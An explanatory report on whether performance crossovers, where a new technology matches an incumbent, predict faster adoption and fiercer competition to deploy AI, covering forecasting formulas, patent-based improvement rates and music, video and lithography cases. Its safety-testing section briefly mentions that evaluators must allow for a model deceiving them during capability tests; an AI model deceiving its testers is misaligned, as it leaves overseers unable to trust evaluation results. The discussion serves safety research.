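# Performance crossover as a signal of when competition to deploy AI intensifies

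## What is a performance crossover, and what is it meant to signal?

A performance crossover is the point at which an improving technology matches the one it may replace, on some stated measure. For example, posting a CD to a distant listener used to be cheaper than sending the same album over the internet, because connections were expensive and the files were large. Then connections became cheaper and better compression shrank the files, while postage prices hardly changed. Eventually a dollar could send more music over the internet than by post, and at about the same time the use of online music began to rise steeply.

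Benson and Magee (2018), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* that a crossover marks the moment when adoption speeds up and firms begin to compete for the new market. They were writing for managers deciding when to invest in a technology. But anyone can try to estimate a crossover in advance, and the estimate might also be useful for AI safety. If competition leads AI companies to spend less time checking that their models are safe, predicting when it will intensify would help predict when those checks will come under pressure.

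### Gaps, rates and the crossover

The incumbent is the method that people now use for a task. It can be older software, a physical process such as the post, or human labour, which is the incumbent for much of the work that AI companies hope to take on. (Benson and Magee call the incumbent the "target" technology and the newcomer the "replacement".)

Comparing the post and the internet requires a common measure, and for music Benson and Magee chose the number of albums delivered per dollar. A connection that costs $5 a month for each megabit per second, running at full speed for thirty days, delivers about 227 uncompressed hour-long albums per dollar, and more with compression. If a stamp costs 50 cents, the post delivers two. The performance gap is the incumbent's performance divided by the newcomer's, here the post's divided by the internet's. It is about 0.009, so the crossover is long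 past. If the connection cost a thousand times as much, the gap would be almost nine and the post would be well ahead. The result depends heavily on the choice of measure, though. Few households use their connection constantly, and for one that uses it a tenth of the time, the internet's advantage is a tenth as large.

A difference in improvement rates closes the gap. The improvement rate is the yearly growth of performance, given as a logarithmic rate unless a percentage sign follows it. A logarithmic rate of 0.69 means that performance doubles every year, which is growth of 100%. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, treat each technology's rate as roughly constant over the long run, with random variation around the trend. They estimated rates for 1,757 areas of technology, ranging from 1.9% a year for mechanical treatment of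 hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for a branch of network management software. They inferred nearly all of these rates from patents. Researchers have good measured records for only about thirty technologies, and hardly anyone has kept such records for software.

Steady rates of improvement make forecasting possible, because the crossover date can then be calculated from today's gap and the difference between the two rates. AI doesn't fit this assumption well, because it tends to improve in jumps and its pace depends on how much the competing companies spend.

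### The bend in the adoption curve

The number of people using a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the product runs out of new users. The pattern is so common that Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, called it the dominant "stylized fact" of the field. The adoption knee is the early bend in the S, where use begins to grow quickly. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, found a sharp knee in sales of new household goods, at which sales rose by more than 400% on average.

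The location of the knee is partly a matter of convention. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, a review of research on how technologies spread, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2004) notes that the curve bends upward most sharply when roughly 15 to 20% of eventual users have adopted the technology, depending on which standard curve is fitted. Benson and Magee place the knee much earlier, when the new technology passes 1% of total use, with 10% as an alternative. The choice can shift the date by a lot. Electric motors already supplied about 4% of the power in American factories in 1898, so by a 1% rule they had passed the knee by then, whereas Hall puts their take-off at about 1910.

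This matters to anyone hoping to use the knee as a warning. A company with 1% of a market can seem unimportant to its rivals, but they have probably noticed it by the time it reaches 15%.

### What Benson and Magee proposed

They hypothesize that the adoption knee comes when the new technology is good enough to satisfy some customers, which is often when it reaches the incumbent's level of performance.

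Matching the incumbent's performance is a practical proxy for being good enough for customers, because the incumbent's performance is easier to measure than what customers need. But a newcomer can meet one standard without meeting the other. Someone who wants a single song needs much less from an internet connection than someone who wants a whole album, and may switch to the internet long before it becomes the better way to get an album. The newcomer can also match the incumbent on the chosen measure and still lack something buyers care about.

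Whether the hypothesis should hold depends on why adoption follows an S-curve, and Hall describes two leading explanations. In one, buyers differ in how much they would gain from the product, and each adopts it once the gain exceeds the cost. As the product gets better or cheaper, it meets the requirements of a few unusual buyers and then those of the large group in the middle. This is close to Benson and Magee's view. In the other explanation, people learn about the product from those who already have it. Adoption can then accelerate as word spreads, even if the product doesn't improve, so there is no particular reason for the knee to fall at the crossover.

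Hall also stresses that buyers can rationally wait. Much of the cost of a new technology comes from retraining people and rearranging work, and a buyer who regrets adopting it can't recover that money. Factories that moved to electric power had to redesign their layout and reassign tasks, which is one reason the change took decades. So a technology can be better than the incumbent on paper long before many people use it.

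Benson and Magee also expect new firms to experiment intensely around the time of the crossover to find out which product people want, and they expect the contest over a dominant design to begin then. A dominant design is the form of a product that most makers and buyers settle on after a period of rival designs, such as the VHS video cassette. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* gives other examples, including the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive.

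In Utterback's account, firms at first compete on what the product can do, while buyers in the early niches pay high prices and nobody is sure which features will matter. Once a dominant design appears, competition moves towards price and the number of rivals begins to fall. Benson and Magee want to predict the earlier period, which is also when a firm learns most from releasing a product. Murmann and Frenken's *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006) explains that firms can reduce their uncertainty about what users need only by building different designs and getting users' reactions to them. A firm that holds its product back therefore loses some of that information as well as sales.

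Murmann and Frenken also show that the concept of a dominant design is unsettled. Some researchers count a design as dominant only once it has held more than half of new sales for at least four years, so they can identify it only in retrospect. Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant design causes the change in competition or results from it. A warning signal therefore has to rest on something observable before the dominant design emerges, and the crossover is a candidate.

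Benson and Magee's evidence is uneven. They tested the link between crossover and adoption quantitatively in two cases, music and video. For the link between adoption and competition, they relied on earlier theory and compared their curves with a few business events, such as the founding of the music-sharing service Napster. They conclude that the evidence favours a connection but that predictions based on it are not highly reliable, and they advise managers to consider a crossover date alongside ordinary business analysis.

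### From crossover to safety testing

Applied to AI safety, the argument becomes a chain:

1. When AI matches the incumbent at a task, adoption of AI for that task speeds up.
2. Faster adoption makes competition between AI companies fiercer.
3. Fiercer competition leads those companies to shorten safety testing.

Benson and Magee proposed only the first two steps. They did not write about AI safety, and their two cases are not relevant to it, because launching a music service too early does little harm to anyone except its investors and perhaps the record companies.

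The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all three would hold in about one case in three. Events could also happen in a different order than the chain assumes. Companies that expect a crossover may start competing for the market before it happens, in which case a warning tied to the crossover date would come too late.

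Deployment competition here means the rivalry among frontier labs to release AI products and win users. It shows in the timing of releases, in prices and in spending. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Union's Code of Practice is a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI. The experts who drafted its safety chapter assumed that the chapter's duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law. With so few competitors, each can watch the others' releases closely.

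### What safety testing involves

Before a frontier lab releases a model, its staff try to find out what harm it could do. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. They test alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers intend, even when it has a chance to do otherwise. They also attack their own safeguards, the filters and monitoring systems meant to stop people from misusing the model. Outsiders do part of this work. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

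The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. Some safety work falls outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in isolated computing environments during research, then testing and monitoring them while the company's own staff use them, and adding further protections when the public gets access. A model can do damage at any of these stages, but release is the stage where a competitor's launch most directly gives a developer reason to hurry.

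Testing takes time largely because a poor result is hard to interpret. A model that fails a hacking test may be incapable of hacking, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that have signed the EU Code must use elicitation methods that are at least as good as the state of the art and match what a realistic attacker could manage. That can mean giving the model more computing time per question, connecting it to software tools, rewriting the prompts, or training it further on the task. Testers must also allow for the possibility that the model is deceiving them. Each of these steps takes work, and a tester who skips one may conclude that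 a dangerous model is safe.

An alarming test result creates more work before release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, so engineers have to build safeguards and someone has to test them. In 2026, an early assessment suggested that OpenAI's model Astra might reach the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company ran additional evaluations, concluded that it did, and decided that release required stronger safeguards.

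Before release, signatories of the EU Code must also submit a safety report covering the risks they identified, what they did about them and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company in a hurry can save time at several of these steps, for example by trying fewer prompts or giving outside evaluators access a week later, and most of the savings would be hard to see from outside.

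### When AI is commercially decisive

A crossover concerns one task and one measure, so a single crossover is unlikely to make a whole industry race to deploy AI. Suppose a model matches human accountants on a professional exam. Clients may still prefer the accountants because the model occasionally makes an expensive mistake, or because a person has to sign the accounts and take responsibility for them. Even if clients did switch, the change would affect only one profession among hundreds.

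The larger event is AI becoming commercially decisive, meaning that buyers would choose it over the incumbent for a large share of paid work. "A large share" is imprecise, so there will be room to argue about whether AI has reached it. The definition depends on what buyers would choose, given price and reliability, rather than on test scores alone. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago, but this did not make AI commercially decisive because hardly anyone pays for chess moves.

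## How is the crossover date calculated, and how far off can it be?

A one-line calculation gives the crossover date from today's performance gap and the two improvement rates. These three numbers are hard to estimate accurately enough, because small errors in them can move the date by years.

### The formula

Suppose that both technologies improve at steady rates. Call the incumbent's performance today I and the newcomer's N, and write kI and kN for their logarithmic improvement rates. After t years the incumbent's performance will be I × e^(kI × t) and the newcomer's will be N × e^(kN × t), where e is about 2.718. The crossover comes when the two are equal. That happens when the newcomer's extra growth, e^((kN − kI) × t), has made up the performance gap, G = I / N. Taking natural logarithms gives the crossover date in years from now:

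t* = ln(G) / (kN − kI)

The numerator is the remaining performance gap between the newcomer and the leader, and the denominator is the rate at which that gap is closing.

For example, suppose the incumbent is eight times better today, the newcomer improves at 0.50 a year and the incumbent at 0.05. Then t* is 2.08 divided by 0.45, or 4.6 years. If the newcomer is already ahead, G is below one and t* is negative, meaning the crossover has passed. If the incumbent is ahead and improves at least as fast as the newcomer, there is no crossover.

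It is easy to mistake logarithmic rates for percentage growth. A logarithmic rate of 0.50 means growth of 65% a year, while growth of 50% a year is a logarithmic rate of only 0.41. If the two rates in the example were 50% and 5% annual growth, the crossover would be 5.8 years away rather than 4.6.

The formula also works only for a measure that can keep growing. A test score can't rise past 100%, so extending its trend at a constant rate will eventually predict impossible scores. Prices and speeds don't have this problem. When the incumbent is human labour, kI can be negative. If people do a task no faster than last year but their wages have risen, a dollar buys less of their work and the crossover comes a little sooner.

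### How errors move the date

The table shows how far the crossover date moves when one estimate is wrong. The middle column uses the example above. The right-hand column uses the same example, except that the newcomer improves much more slowly, at 0.10 a year.

| What turns out to be true | Years to crossover, fast newcomer | Years to crossover, slow newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates were right (gap of 8) | 4.6 | 42 |
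| The gap was 16 | 6.2 | 55 |
| The gap was 4 | 3.1 | 28 |
| The newcomer's rate was 30% lower | 6.9 | 104 |
| The newcomer's rate was 30% higher | 3.5 | 26 |

Misjudging the gap by a factor of two moves the date by ln(2) / (kN − kI), the time the newcomer needs to gain another factor of two on the incumbent. This is 1.5 years for the fast newcomer and fourteen years for the slow one. An error in measuring the gap therefore moves the date less when the newcomer is gaining quickly. This helps in forecasting AI, where people disagree a lot about how good the systems are today.

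Errors in the rates matter more. If the newcomer's true rate is 0.35 rather than 0.50, the crossover takes 6.9 years, 50% longer than forecast. Overestimating the newcomer's rate also causes a larger forecast error than underestimating it by the same amount. An overestimate of 0.15 makes the forecast 2.3 years too early, while an underestimate of 0.15 makes it only 1.2 years too late.

When the two rates are close, the forecast is nearly useless. The slow newcomer closes the gap by only 0.05 a year, so an error of 0.03 in either direction could put the crossover anywhere from 26 to 104 years away. If its rate is overestimated by 0.05 or more, the crossover never happens. Nobody can measure improvement rates that precisely from a few years of data.

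Both kinds of error affected Benson and Magee's crossover date for music. The date moved from 1998 to 1992 when they measured a single song, which has a twentieth of the data, instead of an album. When they replaced the actual yearly figures with a fitted trend, the date was 1996 or 2001, depending on which years they used for the fit.

### From a date to a probability

Since the date is so uncertain, it makes more sense to estimate how likely the newcomer is to be ahead by a given year. Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed a way to do this in *How predictable is technological progress?* and tested it on historical data. They used costs instead of performance because they had cost data for many technologies. This makes little difference to the method, since a falling cost means more performance per dollar.

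In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the past data expects costs to return to that line after a bad year. In a random walk, costs continue from wherever the bad year left them, so the shocks accumulate and the forecast gets less certain the further ahead it goes.

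To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. This can go wrong because of future shocks, and also because the past average may not be the true drift. They show that the expected squared error grows roughly as

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that the forecaster repeats every year.

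Distant forecasts depend heavily on the length of the record. With five yearly changes in the record, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. With thirty yearly changes, the twenty-year figure is only 33. Most series on AI performance or prices are short, so in a forecast more than about five years ahead, a misjudged rate will cause more error than unexpected later events.

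Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting. They made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the six most recent years of costs, and compared them with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding a single number to the model to allow for runs made it match the errors well, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen that number to fit the same errors.

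Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, as one would expect if the rates of progress were fairly steady. But there was some evidence that progress more than eleven years ahead was slower than forecast.

These results are encouraging, but the sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will keep improving. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals. The list also includes transistors, hard drives and DNA sequencing, but no software.

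It isn't clear that another method would do better. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate trends and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. One popular alternative is to fit an S-curve to the technology's progress, assuming that progress will eventually slow. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) compares this with ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models that includes the random walk. The two were about equally accurate, except for a few emerging technologies, where the S-curve did worse. Expert forecasts can also be wrong. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

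### The chance that one technology is ahead

For two competing technologies, Farmer and Lafond give the probability that the newcomer is cheaper after τ years as

P = ½ × [1 + erf(M / (√2 × S))]

M is the newcomer's expected lead at that date, or τ × (kN − kI) − ln(G) in the notation above. S is the typical error in that lead. S² is the sum of the two technologies' K² multiplied by (τ + τ²/m), with an adjustment for runs. The function erf converts the ratio of M to S into an area under the bell curve. The probability is near one when M is large compared with S.

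At the date t* from the simple formula, the expected lead is zero and the newcomer has a 50% chance of being ahead. So a forecast that "the crossover will come in 4.6 years" means that the newcomer's chance of being ahead will reach 50% 4.6 years from now. How quickly that chance rises afterward depends on the noise.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to vary more around their trend. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. A newcomer improving at 0.50 a year would have a K of about 0.40, meaning that in a typical year its performance ends up about 1.5 times better or worse than the trend implies. With this K and five yearly changes on record, their formula gives the newcomer in the example roughly a one in ten chance of being ahead after two years. After ten years, more than twice the forecast time to crossover,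 the chance is still a little under four in five.

If a newcomer is improving quickly, misjudging the performance gap changes the estimated crossover date less. But a fast newcomer's progress is also harder to predict, which offsets much of that advantage.

The formula also treats the shocks to the two technologies as independent, which may be wrong when both depend on the same inputs. It gives the chance that one technology is ahead on a given date, but with noisy prices the lead can switch more than once, so the first crossover may come earlier than these probabilities suggest.

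### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used solar panels to demonstrate the method. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year.

They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal over the long run, got no cheaper on average. The gap is therefore a factor of 3 and the rates differ by 0.10 a year, so the crossover comes after ln(3) / 0.10, or about 11 years, in 2024.

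That date is very uncertain, even with 33 yearly price changes on record. If the competitor's price stayed constant, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 78% in 2033. They also estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Solar panel prices fell faster than the central forecast, which had them reaching the imaginary competitor's price of about 27 cents per watt in 2024. Wholesale prices on the world market fell below that level around the end of the 2010s, about five years early, and by 2024 they were somewhere near 10 to 15 cents. This is still inside the forecast's 95% range for 2024, but that range ran from about 6 cents to $1.24, so landing inside it is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. The method correctly predicted a large fall with wide uncertainty, but a manager who had planned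 around 2024 would have been badly late.

The price of a panel is also only part of the price of solar electricity. Farmer and Lafond stress that installation and other equipment had not fallen in price as quickly as panels, and that storage would matter more as solar grew. They lacked consistent historical data on these costs, so they didn't forecast a crossover between solar and coal power as such. Similarly, the price of running an AI model is only part of what a company pays to get a task done.

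### Estimating rates from patents

Farmer and Lafond needed years of cost data for each technology. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) tried to infer improvement rates from patents instead.

Researchers started with 28 technologies whose improvement rates had already been measured. For each one, they collected the patents that examiners had filed under both a matching American category and a matching international one. Then they looked for patent features that correlated with fast improvement.

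The best single predictor of a technology's improvement rate was how often other patents cited its patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of 0.76. Fast-improving technologies also tended to have more recent patents. The number of patents was a poor predictor, as was the share of citations to scientific papers.

Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, give the resulting equation:

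k = −31.1285 + 0.0155 × (average publication year) + 0.1406 × (average citations within three years)

The equation gives a rate of 0.37 for a technology whose patents date from 2005 on average and receive three early citations each. Oddly, the rate rises to 0.68 if the patents date from 2025 and receive the same number of citations, so the later date alone accounts for the increase. Benson and Magee used patents from 1976 to 2013, and there is little reason to trust the equation far outside that period.

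Triulzi, Alstott and Magee later developed a method that avoids this problem. They measure how central a technology's patents are in the network of patent citations, meaning how often chains of citations between other patents run through them. To correct for the higher scores that older patents and patents in busy fields would get anyway, they compare each patent's score with its scores in a thousand randomly reshuffled versions of the network. The average centrality of a technology's patents has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate. A plausible explanation is that central technologies benefit more from advances made elsewhere.

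Even with a correlation of 0.8, the estimate for an individual technology can be far off. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list measured and estimated rates for 30 technologies, and the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two for 9 of them. They fitted the final equation to the same 30 technologies, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

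An error of that size can move the crossover date by years. In the running example, the crossover is 4.6 years away, but halving the newcomer's rate makes it 10.4 years and doubling the rate makes it 2.2. Some of the errors are larger. Electronic computation, perhaps the closest of the thirty to AI, had a measured rate of 0.33 and an estimated rate of 1.02. With the running example's gap and incumbent, the crossover would come in 7.4 years at the measured rate and 2.1 years at the estimated rate.

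### Why patents are a poor guide to AI

Singh and colleagues used the centrality method to estimate improvement rates, and the twenty fastest-improving areas all involve software. The method has hardly any support at such high rates, so these estimates are a weak basis for an AI rate. None of the thirty technologies used to fit the equation is a software product. The fastest measured rate among them is 0.65 a year, for optical telecommunications, while the estimates for the twenty fastest areas run from about 1.4 to 2.3.

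Singh and colleagues report these rates as percentages, but the figures are logarithmic rates multiplied by 100. The 228.8% for network management software is therefore a rate of 2.288, which would mean performance grew almost tenfold every year, or more than eight-billion-fold in a decade. It is hard to think of a measure that improved this much. Singh and colleagues also note that their software estimates are higher than the rates measured for many algorithms.

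A technology's estimated rate depends exponentially on its average centrality, which runs from zero to one, so raising centrality by 0.1 multiplies the rate by about 1.9. A modest error in placing the technology within the network therefore causes a large error in its rate and, in turn, in the crossover date.

The patent data that Singh and colleagues used is also old, ending in June 2015, before the current generation of AI models existed. Newer patents can't simply be added, because the method sorts patents partly by an American classification whose list of categories was last updated in May 2015. Their version of the centrality measure also requires three years of citations after a patent is granted, which is a long delay in AI.

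Patents may also miss much of the progress in AI. Benson and Magee acknowledge that companies keep some inventions secret and that some discoveries can't be patented. Both limits are probably serious for AI. A frontier lab can improve a model by training it on better data or with more computing power, neither of which requires a new patent, and it has good reasons to keep its training methods secret.

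Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in an area, which they treat as a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. They conclude that advances elsewhere matter more than effort within a field. But AI's recent progress has depended heavily on spending, so this conclusion may not hold for AI, and a forecaster would still need to consider how much the labs spend.

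For AI, direct measurements of price or performance are a better basis for a forecast than patents, even though the records cover only a few years. That should be long enough to show roughly how fast AI has been gaining on the incumbent, provided its progress is steady enough to describe with a single rate.

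## Did adoption take off at the crossover in earlier technologies?

Benson and Magee themselves ran the most direct test of the hypothesis, on the shift from mailing music and video to sending them over the internet. For both music and video, adoption took off within about a year of the crossover. But that match depends on choices they could reasonably have made differently, and research on other technologies describes adoption coming before the crossover, long after it, or not at all.

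### The music and video test

Benson and Magee compared albums per dollar for music and clips per dollar for video. The internet's gains came mostly from cheaper bandwidth. In 2016 dollars, a one-megabit-per-second connection cost about $42,000 a month in 1983 and 63 cents in 2015.

A dollar delivered 0.4 albums over the internet in 1996, 1.87 in 1997 and 2.33 in 1998, while a dollar of postage delivered about 1.92 throughout. The crossover for albums therefore came in 1998, although 1997 was nearly a tie. The video comparison uses a five-minute clip in standard definition, which is about 29 times the size of an album before compression. A dollar delivered 1.9 clips over the internet in 2001 and 3.9 in 2002, against about two by post, so the crossover for video came in 2002.

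Nobody had counted how much music people received online, so Benson and Magee estimated it. They multiplied total internet traffic by the share that was audio and converted the result into minutes of music. They then compared those minutes with the minutes on all the CDs, cassettes and vinyl records sold in the same year. They did the same for video, with DVDs and VHS tapes as the alternatives. Internet music passed 1% in 1999, a year after its crossover, and internet video passed 1% in 2001, a year before its crossover.

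### How the choices move the dates

Benson and Magee repeated the calculation with different units, different incumbents and a different threshold for the adoption knee:

| Date and how it was calculated | Music | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover, main version | 1998 (album) | 2002 (five-minute clip) |
| Crossover, other units | 1992 (song) | 2007 (film), 2008 (HD film) |
| Crossover, driving to a shop instead of using the post | 1997 | 2001 |
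| Crossover, fitted trend instead of yearly figures | 1996 or 2001 | 2001 or 2002 |
| Adoption knee at 1% | 1999 | 2001 |
| Adoption knee at 10% | 2001 | 2003 |

Across these versions, the knee for music falls between two years before the crossover and nine years after it. The knee for video falls between seven years before the crossover and two years after it.

The choice of unit affects the crossover date most. A song has a twentieth of an album's data, so its performance gap is a twentieth as large, which brings the crossover forward by ln(20) / (kN − kI) years. Since ln(20) is about 3.0 and the two dates are six years apart, kN − kI, the rate at which the internet gained on the post, must have been about 0.5 a year. For video, an HD film is about 45 times the size of the clip and its crossover also comes six years later, which implies a rate difference of about 0.64 a year. If the rate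 difference had been only 0.05 a year, switching from albums to songs would have brought the crossover forward by sixty years.

The rate of 0.5 averages over very uneven progress. Between 1992 and 1998 the number of albums per dollar rose about 24-fold, but on a log scale two jumps account for almost 90% of the gain. In 1993 better compression shrank audio files by a factor of 3.7, and in 1997 the price of bandwidth fell by 78%. Benson and Magee's price figures for 1997 come from a different source than those for 1996, so some of that fall may not be real.

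Between the jumps, from 1993 to 1996, the real price of internet bandwidth rose by 12%. A forecaster who applied the formula to those three years would have concluded that the crossover would never happen, but it happened two years later.

The adoption dates look steadier, but they depend on an odd way of counting CDs. Benson and Magee's formula credits each CD with as much compressed music as would fit on the disc, which was about nine hours in 1999 and, because compression had improved, about 29 hours in 2000. Most CDs people bought held an album of about an hour. Counting each CD as one hour, and leaving the other figures alone, puts internet music above 1% in 1997 and above 10% in 1999. The 1% knee then comes a year before the crossover instead of a year after it. The dates are still close, but the crossover can't serve as a warning if adoption takes off first.

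### What two cases can show

Two matches seem fairly impressive at first. If the knee were equally likely to fall in any year from five years before the crossover to five years after, it would land within a year of the crossover by chance in 3 cases out of 11. Two independent cases would both match by chance only about 7% of the time.

But both cases use the same bandwidth prices and postage rates, so they are closer to one case than two. Having several defensible units and two thresholds to choose from also makes it much easier to find a pair of dates that agree.

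Both cases were also known successes. The most useful technologies for testing this hypothesis are those that passed the incumbent and then failed to sell, but nobody would choose one to illustrate it. Benson and Magee also used actual prices, so they tested whether adoption and crossover coincide in retrospect. A manager in 1993 would have had to forecast the crossover as well.

The choice of a five-minute clip is hard to defend for video, because the DVDs that Netflix posted to its customers held whole films. For a film in standard definition, the crossover came in 2007, six years after internet video passed 1%. Benson and Magee regard YouTube's launch in 2005 and Netflix's announcement of streaming in 2007 as a little late for their 2002 crossover. However, Netflix's announcement came in the same year as the crossover for films. Perhaps clips and films were separate markets, each with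 its own crossover, but then a forecaster needs to know which market matters before making the forecast.

Delivery costs may not have driven the switch to downloading music. In the late 1990s, an album on CD cost roughly $15 and posting it cost about 33 cents. Napster let people have the album for free, so they saved far more on the music than on postage. Probably few of them started using Napster because bandwidth had become cheaper than postage.

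Benson and Magee conclude that the link exists but doesn't give highly reliable predictions. The evidence for the link is perhaps a little weaker than their conclusion implies.

### Do faster-improving technologies spread faster?

A larger sample supports a more modest claim, that products tend to spread faster when their core technology improves faster. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared the two rates for 18 products in the United States, from cars and tractors to DVD players and MRI scanners. The dishwasher took about fifty years to reach a tenth of American households, and the electric motors inside it improved by about 0.03 a year. The DVD player took three years, and optical storage improved by about 0.27 a year.

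Across the whole sample, an improvement rate 0.10 higher was associated with about 36% faster growth from launch to 10% of the market, or about 24% after allowing for price and type of buyer. The relationship weakened as products spread, and between 30% and 50% of the market it was no longer statistically significant. Woo and Magee attribute this mainly to saturation, since the technologies kept improving at about the same pace.

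Improvement therefore seems to matter most early in the adoption curve, as Benson and Magee's argument requires. But Woo and Magee didn't compare the products with the incumbents they replaced, so their results don't show whether adoption took off before, at or after the crossover. Faster improvement would bring adoption forward whether buyers were waiting for half the incumbent's performance or twice as much.

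Improvement rates alone also account for only about 45% of the variation in early adoption speed. Laptops spread more slowly than DVD players, taking about nineteen years to reach a tenth of households, even though microprocessors improved faster than the optical storage in DVD players. Every product in the sample eventually reached half of its market, so this study, too, provides no evidence about products that failed.

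Woo and Magee's data suggest another reason why online music took off when it did. Their adoption speeds imply that the internet reached about 10% of American households by 1995, 30% by 1999 and half by 2001. In 1992, when sending a song online was already cheaper than mailing it, hardly any households had an internet connection. Music and video may both have taken off online once enough people were connected, regardless of when sending them online became cheaper than mailing them.

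### Adoption after the crossover

The management writer Richard Foster argued in 1986, before Benson and Magee's paper, that a new technology takes over when its performance passes the old one's. His argument became a standard account of how one technology replaces another. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, argue that this account overlooks everything else a buyer needs to use the technology.

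They distinguish a technology's performance as developed from its performance as used. An electric car's battery and design determine how well it drives, but its usefulness on a long journey also depends on charging stations. Charging stations are complements, products that users need alongside the technology and that someone else may have to supply. When complements are missing, a technology that outperforms its rival in the laboratory can still be less useful in practice.

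Adner and Kapoor tested this on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The finer the pattern it can print, the more circuits fit on a chip. The smallest feature it can print is given by

smallest feature = process factor × wavelength / numerical aperture

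The numerical aperture depends on the lens and the tool's design, and the process factor depends on the mask and the resist, which are the complements here.

This formula shows how a new tool's lead can disappear. Reducing the wavelength of light from 248 to 193 nanometres makes the smallest feature 22% smaller, if nothing else changes. But if better masks and resists reduce the old tools' process factor by 22%, the old tools can print features just as small. And if nobody has yet developed a good resist for the new wavelength, the new tools will have a higher process factor and may print no better than the old ones.

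Between 1972 and 2009, ten new generations of lithography equipment went on sale to chipmakers. At launch, each could print finer features than the dominant generation, so the crossover had already happened on the industry's main measure. Chipmakers were well informed and badly wanted finer features. If a crossover were enough to start adoption, all ten generations should have taken off quickly.

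Adoption of some generations of lithography tools took off at the crossover, including the generation that put a layer of liquid between the lens and the wafer. The 248-nanometre and 193-nanometre tools took much longer. X-ray and electron-beam tools never took off, despite years of development.

Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by asking whether the new tools needed complements that didn't exist yet, and whether the old tools could still be improved. They expected the quickest change where the complements were ready and the old technology had little room to improve, and the slowest where the complements weren't ready and the old technology had more room to improve. If the complements were ready but the old technology kept improving, they expected the old and new technologies would coexist for a long time.

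In the remaining combination, the old technology has stopped improving but the new one lacks a complement. The old technology keeps its market share for years, then loses it rapidly once the complement arrives. Adoption figures would provide little warning of the change, which makes this combination the hardest to anticipate. A forecaster would do better to follow progress on the complement.

The lithography evidence fits this explanation well and clearly puts adoption after the crossover, sometimes by many years. But it shares a weakness with the music and video cases. Adner and Kapoor judged how serious each obstacle had been partly from interviews with industry experts, who already knew which generations had succeeded. These experts could easily remember a missing resist as a serious obstacle when the tool that needed it had failed.

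In many cases, the crossover was probably measured wrongly, and adoption would have followed promptly if performance had been measured in actual use. But this measure makes the hypothesis harder to apply, because performance in actual use is much more difficult to forecast than the resolution of a lens or the price of a solar panel.

When a technology is improving quickly, buyers can also hold back because they expect next year's model to be far better. Woo and Magee acknowledge this effect but couldn't test for it, so their figures show only that it wasn't strong enough to reverse the overall pattern.

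### Adoption before the crossover

Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruptive innovation in the 1990s, argued that a product can take a market while it is still worse than the incumbent's. Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, until those products perform better than most other customers need. A newcomer that is worse on the main measure can then take the market once it is good enough, if it offers another advantage, such as convenience or small size.

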